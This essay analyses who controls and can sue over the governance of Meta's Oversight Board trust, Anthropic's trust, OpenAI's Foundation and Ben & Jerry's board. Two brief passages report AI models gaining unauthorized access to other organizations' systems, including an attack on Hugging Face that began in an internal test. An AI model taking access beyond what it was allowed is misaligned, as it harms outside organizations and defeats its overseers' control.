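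Meta reviews the trust's annual reports to judge the Board's effectiveness and decide its future funding. This gives Meta a conflict of interest, because it loses when the Board rules against it, though some review is reasonable, since a funder should not have to pay for a body that decides few cases or wastes money. The trustees are also under pressure to keep Meta's funding, because their own pay comes from the trust. They could look for other donors, since the trust agreement lets any American person or company contribute, but few outsiders would have a reason to pay for reviews of Meta's decisions unless they ran platforms that wanted the same service.

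Meta could therefore stop funding the board without anyone's permission, but the cut would take effect slowly. The trustees would have to either cut staff at once or spend the reserve until it ran out. Experienced staff and members might leave well before then.

### What can Meta limit without an amendment?

The bylaws exclude disputes about WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram's private messages, Marketplace listings, fundraisers and spam from the Board's review. Meta can open these areas to review whenever it chooses. It has extended the Board's work to Threads, which launched after the Board began, but the Board cannot demand such an extension.

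Meta also decides whether certain legal exclusions bar a case from the Board's review. For example, a case is ineligible if a decision to leave up an unlawful post could expose Meta to criminal liability. Meta must give the Board its reasons, but the bylaws provide no procedure for the Board to overrule Meta's decision. Meta can refuse the Board's requests for information that it considers unnecessary, technically impossible to supply or legally sensitive.

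Meta must normally carry out the Board's decision on a case within seven days. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on those only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. For example, if thousands of people have posted the same video and the Board decides that one copy should be restored, Meta must restore that copy but largely decides for itself whether to restore the others.

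Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it may reject them. If the Board thinks a rule is harmful, it can order Meta to restore a post removed under that rule, but it can only recommend that Meta change the rule.

### The policy changes of January 2025

Meta did not consult the Board before announcing changes to its content moderation on 7 January 2025. It said it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, allowing more speech about subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and cut back its automated searches for less serious violations.

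The charter lets Meta decide when to ask the Board for advice on its policies, so Meta had no duty to consult the Board before changing them. The Board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. In April 2025, in its first decisions to address the changes, it was much more critical. It said that Meta had announced them hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta study those effects and report on them regularly, but Meta was free to reject these recommendations.

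The changes affected the Board's future cases as well as Meta's users, because the Board judges whether Meta's decisions are consistent with Meta's own policies and values. Suppose a user reports an insult that the old rules banned and the new rules allow. Before the change, the Board could have ordered its removal by applying Meta's policy. It would now have to rely on Meta's broader values or human rights principles, and under the charter it must pay particular attention to the harm of removing speech.

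Meta also narrowed a role it had planned for the Board when it ended fact-checking in the United States. The bylaws say that users will someday be able to appeal when fact-checkers rate their posts false, but without the program there would be no new ratings in the United States to appeal. Meta did this without changing the clause, which was still in the bylaws in June 2025.

Meta can reasonably defend writing the rules itself and having the Board apply them. Courts apply laws that legislatures write, and a small group of unelected members should perhaps not write the speech rules for billions of people. The comparison is weaker on accountability, because users cannot replace the people who write Meta's policies the way voters can replace a legislature. Consulting the Board first would have been a modest check, since Meta could have published the advice and still made the final decision.

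### Who decides for Meta?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, held about 61% of the shareholder vote in 2025. Most of his votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. He can elect or remove Meta's directors even if every other shareholder opposes him.

The trust agreement gives Meta as a company the power to appoint trustees, approve amendments and refuse funding, and reserves none of these powers for Meta's independent directors. Meta's managers may make many of these decisions, but they work for Zuckerberg. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, share their control among seven people. Meta's other shareholders could ask the company to keep funding the Board or to consult it on policy, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg if he refused.

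Meta could permanently reduce this control without anyone else's agreement. The trust agreement lets it give up any of its powers over the trust by written notice, and if it gives up its rights to consent, it can't take them back. It can also assign those rights to another person or organization, but that would protect the Board less, because Meta can withdraw an assignment for any reason.

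## Who can go to court when the rules are broken?

Meta's charter forbids the trustees from dismissing Oversight Board members over their decisions, and OpenAI has promised California that only its Foundation will appoint the company's directors. Such rules protect overseers only if someone has the right to ask a court to enforce them. Lawyers call this right "standing", and a judge must dismiss a case from anyone who lacks it, even if the rule was clearly broken.

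Anthropic's trust and the Oversight Board's trust are purpose trusts, so they have no beneficiaries who could sue. *Independence With a Purpose* (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, 2019) explains that courts traditionally refused to enforce such trusts, so the trustee could choose whether to carry out the purpose. People typically used these trusts for the care of graves and animals.

Charities were the exception. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* notes that the attorney general enforces charitable trusts but has no interest in purely private purposes. American law makes a similar distinction. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so attorneys general supervise it. Nobody supervises Anthropic's trust or Meta's in this way unless the trust agreement or a court appoints someone to do it.

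### How Delaware fills the gap

Delaware's statute on purpose trusts calls that person an "enforcer". The trust agreement can appoint one, and the Court of Chancery can do so if the agreement does not. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which took effect on 21 August 2025 and applies to older trusts too, sets out the role:

- Anyone with an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust agreement provides otherwise.
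- The agreement can give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to enforce the trust.
- Enforcers must serve the trust rather than themselves, unless the agreement releases them from that duty.
- Every serving enforcer must consent to certain changes that the other parties agree on out of court, again unless the agreement provides otherwise.

The law firm Morris Nichols, in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), welcomes the rule on out-of-court changes because it saves time and expense. The rule also makes a trust that has no enforcer easier to change, since nobody outside the trust needs to agree.

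### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. The lawyers don't give the required percentage or holding period, but both should be in the trust agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

The company and these shareholders can take the trustees to court if, for example, the trustees use their votes to reward friends. But the trust exists to restrain the company and its shareholders. If the trustees stopped looking for their own candidates and elected whomever Anthropic's managers suggested, they would be neglecting the trust's purpose. The company and these shareholders would benefit from that neglect, yet only they would have a clear right to sue over it.

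A shareholder lawsuit is unlikely but possible, because shareholders do not all want the same thing. A charity that had held a large block of donated shares for several years might sue trustees who had become too passive. It would need to meet the threshold for suing, and winning would make its own investment less profitable.

According to the lawyers, the threshold depends on equity rather than votes. Amazon and Google may therefore be able to sue the trustees even though their Class N shares ordinarily carry no votes. Someone who bought shares in the public offering would have to wait before suing. The waiting period keeps out funds that buy shares only to sue, but also new investors with genuine complaints.

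Delaware's 2025 changes may discourage some selfish lawsuits. If the company and the shareholders count as enforcers, they must act for the trust's purpose unless the trust agreement removes that duty. Where the duty applies, an investor who sued cautious trustees only to raise the share price would breach it.

Other people could try asking the Court of Chancery to appoint a different enforcer, but few would qualify. Everyone has an interest in the long-term benefit of humanity, so it is almost a perfect example of a general public interest. A company harmed by an Anthropic model might have a better argument. Not For Private Gain mentions that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's and Meta's, have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. But a harmed company would have to connect its loss to something the trustees did, and the trust agreement may bar its petition entirely.

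### Can the trustees sue Anthropic?

The trustees hold the Class T share, so they can sue as shareholders if Anthropic ignores that share's rights. If the company refused to seat a director they had elected, they could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who held the seat. They could also challenge an amendment that weakened the Class T share without a separate class vote. These are the trust's strongest legal protections because they do not depend on investors who may want the trust to fail.

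The trustees would need money for lawyers, however, and they rely on Anthropic for resources. Their agreement with the company lets them request resources reasonably appropriate for the trust's purpose. A dispute over whether Anthropic should pay for a lawsuit against itself could delay an urgent case.

New trustees would also decide whether to sue. If someone replaced the trustees unlawfully, the old trustees would first have to persuade a court that they still held office. If shareholders had instead used the override correctly, the old trustees would have no case because nobody would have broken a rule.

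### Who can sue over a public benefit corporation's balance?

Shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI Group can also sue the directors for failing to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

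Anthropic's listing made this threshold far easier to meet. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $7.6 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected at its listing, the required $2 million is less than 0.0002% of the company, and two thousand people with $1,000 each could qualify together. OpenAI Group is still unlisted. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion, so only very large investors can sue.

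Anthropic's trust owns one share with no economic rights, which is not enough to meet the threshold, so the trustees cannot bring this kind of case unless other shareholders join them. Otherwise, they have to rely on choosing better directors.

Most plaintiffs who can sue would still lose, because directors have so much freedom in how they balance competing interests. A delay to make a model safer would normally survive a challenge, and so would a release that the board had discussed properly. Shareholders therefore have little legal power to force directors to delay or release a model. The law is most useful against directors who never considered the public or who had a personal interest in the decision.

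Members of the public cannot bring such a case, since directors do not owe them a duty just because the company affects them or has promised a public benefit. Someone injured by an AI product may be able to claim compensation, but cannot ask a court to order the directors to give safety more weight.

Advanced AI may affect everyone, and directors could hardly run a company if anyone in the world could sue over their priorities. But this limit on who can sue leaves investors to enforce a duty meant partly to protect people from investors' interests.

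### Who can enforce OpenAI's mission?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue if the OpenAI Foundation's directors misuse charitable assets, and neither needs to own shares or show a personal loss. California's attorney general can also rely on the memorandum OpenAI signed.

The Foundation could sue OpenAI Group, for example if the company issued new Class N stock without approval. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to approve a lawsuit over a decision they had probably helped make. The attorneys general matter most when both boards agree to something that harms the mission.

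Outsiders can only ask the attorneys general to act. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain urged them to study what OpenAI disclosed in its first yearly report on its mission. The group could not see the agreement under which the company provides staff and services to the Foundation, and it found no public information about how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general. Because the group lacks standing, it cannot use a lawsuit to obtain this information.

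Other states can sue OpenAI under their own laws. Not For Private Gain cites a case that Florida's attorney general has brought over risks to minors. A case like this can lead to penalties for OpenAI or safer products for the state's residents, but it would not let Florida decide who runs the Foundation.

California also has power over OpenAI outside charity law. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, the state's AI safety law, and with a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework. OpenAI made stricter promises in its older Preparedness Framework, such as stopping further development when a model reaches critical capability in certain areas. The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one applies largely to models it deploys outside the company. This difference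 matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

### What did Musk v. OpenAI decide?

As a donor, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. He helped found the nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million through an intermediary and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, and the defendants eventually included OpenAI, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of "stealing a charity" by building a business on top of it.

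According to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, Musk sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. If he had won, a court could have undone the restructuring at a donor's request, even though two attorneys general had allowed it.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the decision fell to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who immediately accepted the jury's finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

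Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, meaning an unfair gain at someone else's expense. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. Musk argued that he did not understand the full change at OpenAI until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner.

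The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not reject the case on the ground that only an attorney general may enforce a charity's purpose. A federal judge must dismiss claims if the plaintiff lacks standing, so letting Musk's claims reach a jury suggests that the judge thought he had enough of an interest to bring them. This gives some encouragement to other large donors, though not to people who never donated, and a trial court's view does not bind other courts.

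The time limits are a serious obstacle for any donor, because a charity can change gradually, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but may be too late after waiting for the harm to become obvious. Musk was in a worse position than most donors because he knew the organization from the inside. Someone who learned of a change only when OpenAI announced it could argue that the time limit started later.

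Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If that court decided he had sued in time, the question of whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises could return to trial. A separate appeal by his company xAI, which International Business Times reported in the summer of 2026, concerns trade secrets about data centers and has no bearing on OpenAI's mission.

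### Can a user or a Board member enforce Meta's trust?

The main text of the Oversight Board's trust agreement does not appoint an enforcer. One clause protects the corporate trustee from liability to any enforcer appointed under Delaware's statute, so the drafters considered that one might be appointed. Someone would have to ask the Court of Chancery to do so.

Thomas and colleagues explain that Facebook chose a purpose trust partly because it could not treat all its users as beneficiaries. Reviewing posts also would not ordinarily count as a charitable purpose. The choice made sense for a service with billions of users, but it left both users and attorneys general without the standing to sue that they might otherwise have had.

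An ordinary user who thinks the trustees run the Board badly has only a general public interest. A user whose own case the Board had decided would have a better argument. Suppose the Board ordered Meta to restore a post and Meta refused. The user could ask for an enforcer, but the enforcer would have a weak promise to work with, because the trust agreement commits Meta only to saying that it and its platforms "intend to follow" decisions about individual posts. The charter's promise is firmer, but the trust agreement treats the charter as a guideline for the trustees.

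The Board's company could be a better plaintiff because, according to Thomas and colleagues, it has a service contract with Facebook. But trustees chosen by Meta manage that company.

A Board member is in a stronger position than a user. If the company failed to pay a member, the member could sue over their own contract. Being paid from the trust does not make the member a beneficiary, and Morris Nichols notes that such payments do not give the recipient a beneficiary's right to demand accounts. To challenge how the trustees run the trust, the member would probably have to ask for an enforcer. Because the member's work is the reason the trust exists, a court could well find that the member has a greater interest than the general public.

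An enforcer would then face several obstacles in the Oversight Board's trust agreement:

- The trustees are personally liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose. The enforcer must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.
- The trust can pay the trustees' legal costs in advance.
- Meta can excuse a trustee's conflict of interest, which removes one possible ground for a lawsuit.
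- The trustees have almost no duty to give information to outsiders.

The limit on personal liability might not stop a court from reversing a decision. If the trustees dismissed a member because of a ruling against Meta, an enforcer could ask the court to reinstate the member without asking for damages. The enforcer would still need to find out why the trustees dismissed the member.

Meta can learn much more. If it reasonably suspects fraud or another violation of the law, it can conduct an audit, and the trustees must cooperate. It can also protest the trust's financial statements within 60 days. If it does not, the agreement releases the trustees as if a court had approved the accounts, which might protect them from someone else's later complaint about how they spent the money.

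The agreement gives trustees one useful way to have a court make a decision instead of Meta. If fewer than three individual trustees remain and Meta fails to fill the vacancy within 90 days, any remaining trustee can ask a court to appoint a successor. If no trustees remain, a former trustee can do so, and the trust pays the costs. Meta therefore cannot disable the trust just by leaving seats empty, though it can avoid the court by appointing people it likes.

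### Are public enforcers better than private ones?

Attorneys general can act for people who have no shares in OpenAI and never gave it money. They can also investigate before they sue, which helps when the evidence is inside the company. No official has the same general responsibility for the trust that oversees Anthropic or the one that oversees Meta's content decisions.

Critics object to relying on attorneys general because these officials have small staffs and their own political interests. An office that also handles fraud and consumer complaints may not have anyone to follow each change in OpenAI's governance. Outside experts can help, but officials must first notice a problem and decide to pursue it. An attorney general may also hesitate to confront a large local employer, or may sue a company mainly because it is unpopular with voters. Outsiders usually cannot go to court to correct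 either mistake.

The 2025 restructuring is the best evidence against this objection. Both attorneys general examined OpenAI's plan closely, and the nonprofit kept control. But OpenAI wanted their agreement before going ahead, so they could obtain concessions without winning a lawsuit. An attorney general who now believes that OpenAI has broken a condition may have to sue, which takes more work and has a less certain outcome. The objection is therefore stronger for routine supervision than for a large transaction that needs the states' cooperation.

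Private parties can sue when officials will not, but they need money and a reason to spend it. Musk had both, but he also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. A competitor can still have a valid claim, and few disinterested donors could afford a case of that size. Musk lost, but the trial produced sworn testimony from Kolter and Taylor about how the Foundation oversees safety. Not For Private Gain later used that testimony in its assessment.

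Anthropic's investors are also wealthy enough to sue, but while they have good reason to challenge trustees who cost them money, they have little reason to challenge trustees who do nothing. Delaware law would allow a better arrangement, in which Anthropic's trust agreement appoints an enforcer with no stake in the company, its own budget and a right to see internal documents. Meta and the Oversight Board's trustees could amend their agreement to do the same. The company should not choose the enforcer, since it could pick someone unlikely to sue. The agreement could leave the choice to the Court of Chancery.

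## Have overseers lost power without any change to the rules?

A court can enforce a rule only if someone breaks it. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days, although nobody had amended the nonprofit's bylaws or violated them to remove a director. The directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose case now features in the debate about AI companies, lost their seats after the owner introduced new eligibility requirements.

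### How OpenAI's directors came to replace themselves

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The crisis took five days:

1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.
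2. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to colleagues who wanted to follow them.
3. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal.
4. Late on 21 November, the directors agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined.

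Accounts of the departures differ. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that two of the three directors who fired Altman resigned, a count that apparently leaves out Sutskever. Fried and Reiter write that all but one of the original directors left, which fits the list above.

Altman's opponents had the votes and the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft and the staff had no right to dismiss or choose directors. Only directors could elect directors, so the outgoing directors had to approve their own replacements. Altman did not get his board seat back until the following year, which shows that they still had some bargaining power.

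The directors could have refused to leave. They would then have controlled a company with few employees, while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because holding out could have ended the nonprofit's influence over the technology without slowing its development.

The staff's threat was credible for two reasons. First, Microsoft was ready to hire them as a group. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI after ChatGPT's debut, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Second, the dismissal put at risk the value of the staff's equity in a company worth more than $80 billion.

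Money may not fully explain the letter. The directors gave the staff little explanation, and many employees probably trusted Altman more than directors they rarely met. If the lack of explanation was decisive, a board with a stronger public case and a successor ready might have succeeded, but better preparation would have helped much less if the equity was decisive. The letter alone doesn't show which motive mattered more, because employees with either one would have signed it.

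Fried told Gioino in 2026 that "all the board members who cared about safety are gone", and noted that leading safety researchers had left as well. This fairly describes the directors who lost, but it is too harsh on the board that followed, since Zico Kolter, who joined later, chairs a committee that has twice asked for a model to be delayed. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board, although D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, still sits on it.

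### Could the same pressure work at Anthropic?

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it could not. An Anthropic spokesperson gave part of the reason in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* in December 2023, saying that the trust would not be able to dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had appointed most of the board.

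That was accurate, but directors chosen by the trustees could still dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. A sudden dismissal is less likely, though, because the trustees would first have to appoint directors willing to do it, and those directors would have their own duties to the company.

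If the directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they could face the same threat of mass resignation as OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have already left one employer together, and several rivals would want to hire them and their staff. At a listed company, a fall in the share price would also show within hours how much the dispute was costing shareholders. The trustees' right to elect directors would not stop anyone from resigning.

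Employees could also use this leverage to support the overseers. If many of them threatened to leave because managers had ignored a safety warning, the managers would have to take the trustees more seriously. But the threat would have to be coordinated. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism and kept his job.

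### How Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement gave the Ben & Jerry's board eleven seats. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own members. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of that group requested it. On paper, they were about as secure as the directors of the OpenAI Foundation.

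Unilever kept control of everything that the agreement did not give to the board. It appointed the chief executive, who ran the business and supervised the staff. In July 2021, the independent directors wanted to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. The chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors could not stop the company from publishing the altered announcement on its website, so they sent a separate statement to NBC.

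The directors sued Unilever in 2022, accusing it, among other things, of withholding charitable donations and their own pay. The two sides settled that December, but the directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and payments promised in the settlement. They later added a claim that it had ousted a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

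In March 2024 an arbitrator sided with Unilever in one dispute, finding that it had acted reasonably when it refused to fund two organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. But Unilever's control of the staff, the website and the money let it frustrate the directors for years while they kept their seats. Meta's policy changes in January 2025 similarly narrowed what the Oversight Board could achieve, though they did not reduce its formal powers.

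Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream business in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's became part of The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That month Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for its directors, and Mittal lost her seat. By 1 January 2026, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, only the chief executive and one director appointed by Unilever remained on the board.

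Magnum argues that the independent directors became "ineligible", some because they had served too long and others because of alleged misconduct, and that it did not remove them. This matters because the 2000 rules let only the independent directors ask for a removal. If the owner can decide who is eligible, it can avoid that rule. For example, if the directors it disliked had all served for ten years, it could set a limit of nine.

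Term limits are common, and a board that elects itself may need them more than most, since nobody outside it can replace a director who has stayed too long. *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* quotes Magnum as saying that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". But a reasonable limit can be unlawful if it is imposed by a party without the authority to do so. The independent directors could have adopted the same limit themselves, with a delay that gave them time to choose successors.

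### Where the Ben & Jerry's dispute stands

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he read the merger agreement as not letting the independent directors or the brand's charitable foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board, although they had the right to choose directors.

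Castel let the directors challenge the new eligibility requirements, so the central question of whether Magnum could impose them is still open. The directors can also pursue payments they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement. Magnum is now the main defendant.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation with another charity. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the brand, said the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. Under the 2000 rules, the sitting independent directors choose new ones, but by Magic Baltimore's account there were none left.

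Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reports that the board had five members in late October, which matches the two who remained in January plus the three newcomers. Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares in it. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that the plan needs Magnum's approval and that Magnum told Reuters the brand was not for sale.

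Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in a separate case. She says they tried to discredit her because she supports Palestinian rights. Magnum says she behaved abusively and fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Both companies want the court to dismiss her suit.

The brand still campaigns. In September 2026 a spokesperson told Food Processing (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026) that the brand had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and had criticized the Trump administration over postal voting. Cohen says the brand has become much quieter. The campaigns show that Magnum tolerates some political speech, including speech that could anger the government. They don't show what would happen if the board wanted to say something Magnum opposed, which was the situation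 the independent directors were meant to handle.

Fried and Reiter describe the overseers of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as "fully insulated", because investors had no vote that could remove them. In both cases, the insulation was weaker than it looked. OpenAI's directors lasted five days after they used their main power. The Ben & Jerry's directors lasted more than four years after their 2021 announcement, but Magnum cleared the board within weeks of the spin-off.

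### Can Anthropic's trustees block a decision?

Anthropic's trustees have not tested their power in this way, and press accounts differ on how much they have. Bilanz wrote on 22 October 2026 that the trust could block important decisions. The prospectus Anthropic published four days later supports a narrower reading, in which the trust exercises its authority through its say over who sits on the board. NDTV Profit also reaches this conclusion.

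The trustees therefore have no general veto. They can block changes that would weaken their own share, but according to Anthropic's 2023 account, they get only advance notice of certain other major actions. A wider veto would have to come from the trust agreement or another contract, and the Reuters report on the October filing mentions none.

Bilanz may have meant that directors chosen by the trust can vote a proposal down. They can if enough of them agree, but they do not have to vote as the trustees wish. If one of these directors disagreed with the trustees, the trustees would have to find a replacement while the decision went ahead.

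### What have the trustees done?

The trustees' clearest actions are their appointments to the board, although they left seats empty for long periods. Anthropic says they also advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. According to press reports, they meet regularly with management and had a part in limiting the release of Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models.

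The right to advance notice is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic could notify the trustees of every major action and never change its plans. Regular meetings are better evidence, since they give trustees a chance to object before managers commit to a decision, but trustees can also spend a meeting mostly listening to a briefing.

The Mythos decision would be the most important item if the trustees changed the outcome, which would mean that Anthropic's managers wanted a wider release and gave way. But the managers also had reasons to be careful, because a model that helped criminals would damage the company's reputation and could bring lawsuits. If managers and trustees both favored a limited release, the company would probably have done the same thing without a trust. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when serving the public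 becomes costly. Limiting Mythos may have reduced Anthropic's revenue, but it tested the trustees' power only if the managers thought the loss was too great.

### How much can a quiet record show?

The trustees have never publicly opposed Anthropic. They may usually agree with its managers, settle disagreements in private, or give way, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Ben & Jerry's is an example of private influence. In 2008 its chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected because the closure would have devastated the local economy, and that Unilever dropped the plan. They described this in a court filing in 2022. Someone who judged their influence in 2010 by their public disputes with Unilever would have underestimated it. The account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Unilever might explain the decision differently.

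A few years without a public dispute are weak evidence that Anthropic's trust is passive. Suppose a passive trust never resists its company, while an active one resists often but settles almost everything in private, so that a dispute becomes public in only one year out of twenty. An observer who starts out thinking the trust is equally likely to be active or passive should still put the chance that it is active at about 46% after three quiet years, and about 26% after twenty. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever active overseers rarely quarrel in public.

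A lack of public disputes in the past is also a poor guide to what happens once a dispute becomes public. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked without open conflict for two decades and then broke down over one decision. Before November 2023, few people outside OpenAI would have guessed that its directors would dismiss Altman, or that the staff could reverse the decision in five days.

Better evidence would have to show what the managers wanted before the trustees became involved. Anthropic or the trustees could publish, after a delay, how often the trustees received notice of a major action, how often they objected and whether the company then changed its plans. They could leave out the details of each case to protect trade secrets. Several objections, some followed by changed plans, would be good evidence that the trustees have influence. If the trustees had never objected, outsiders would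 still not know whether they had agreed with the managers or given way.
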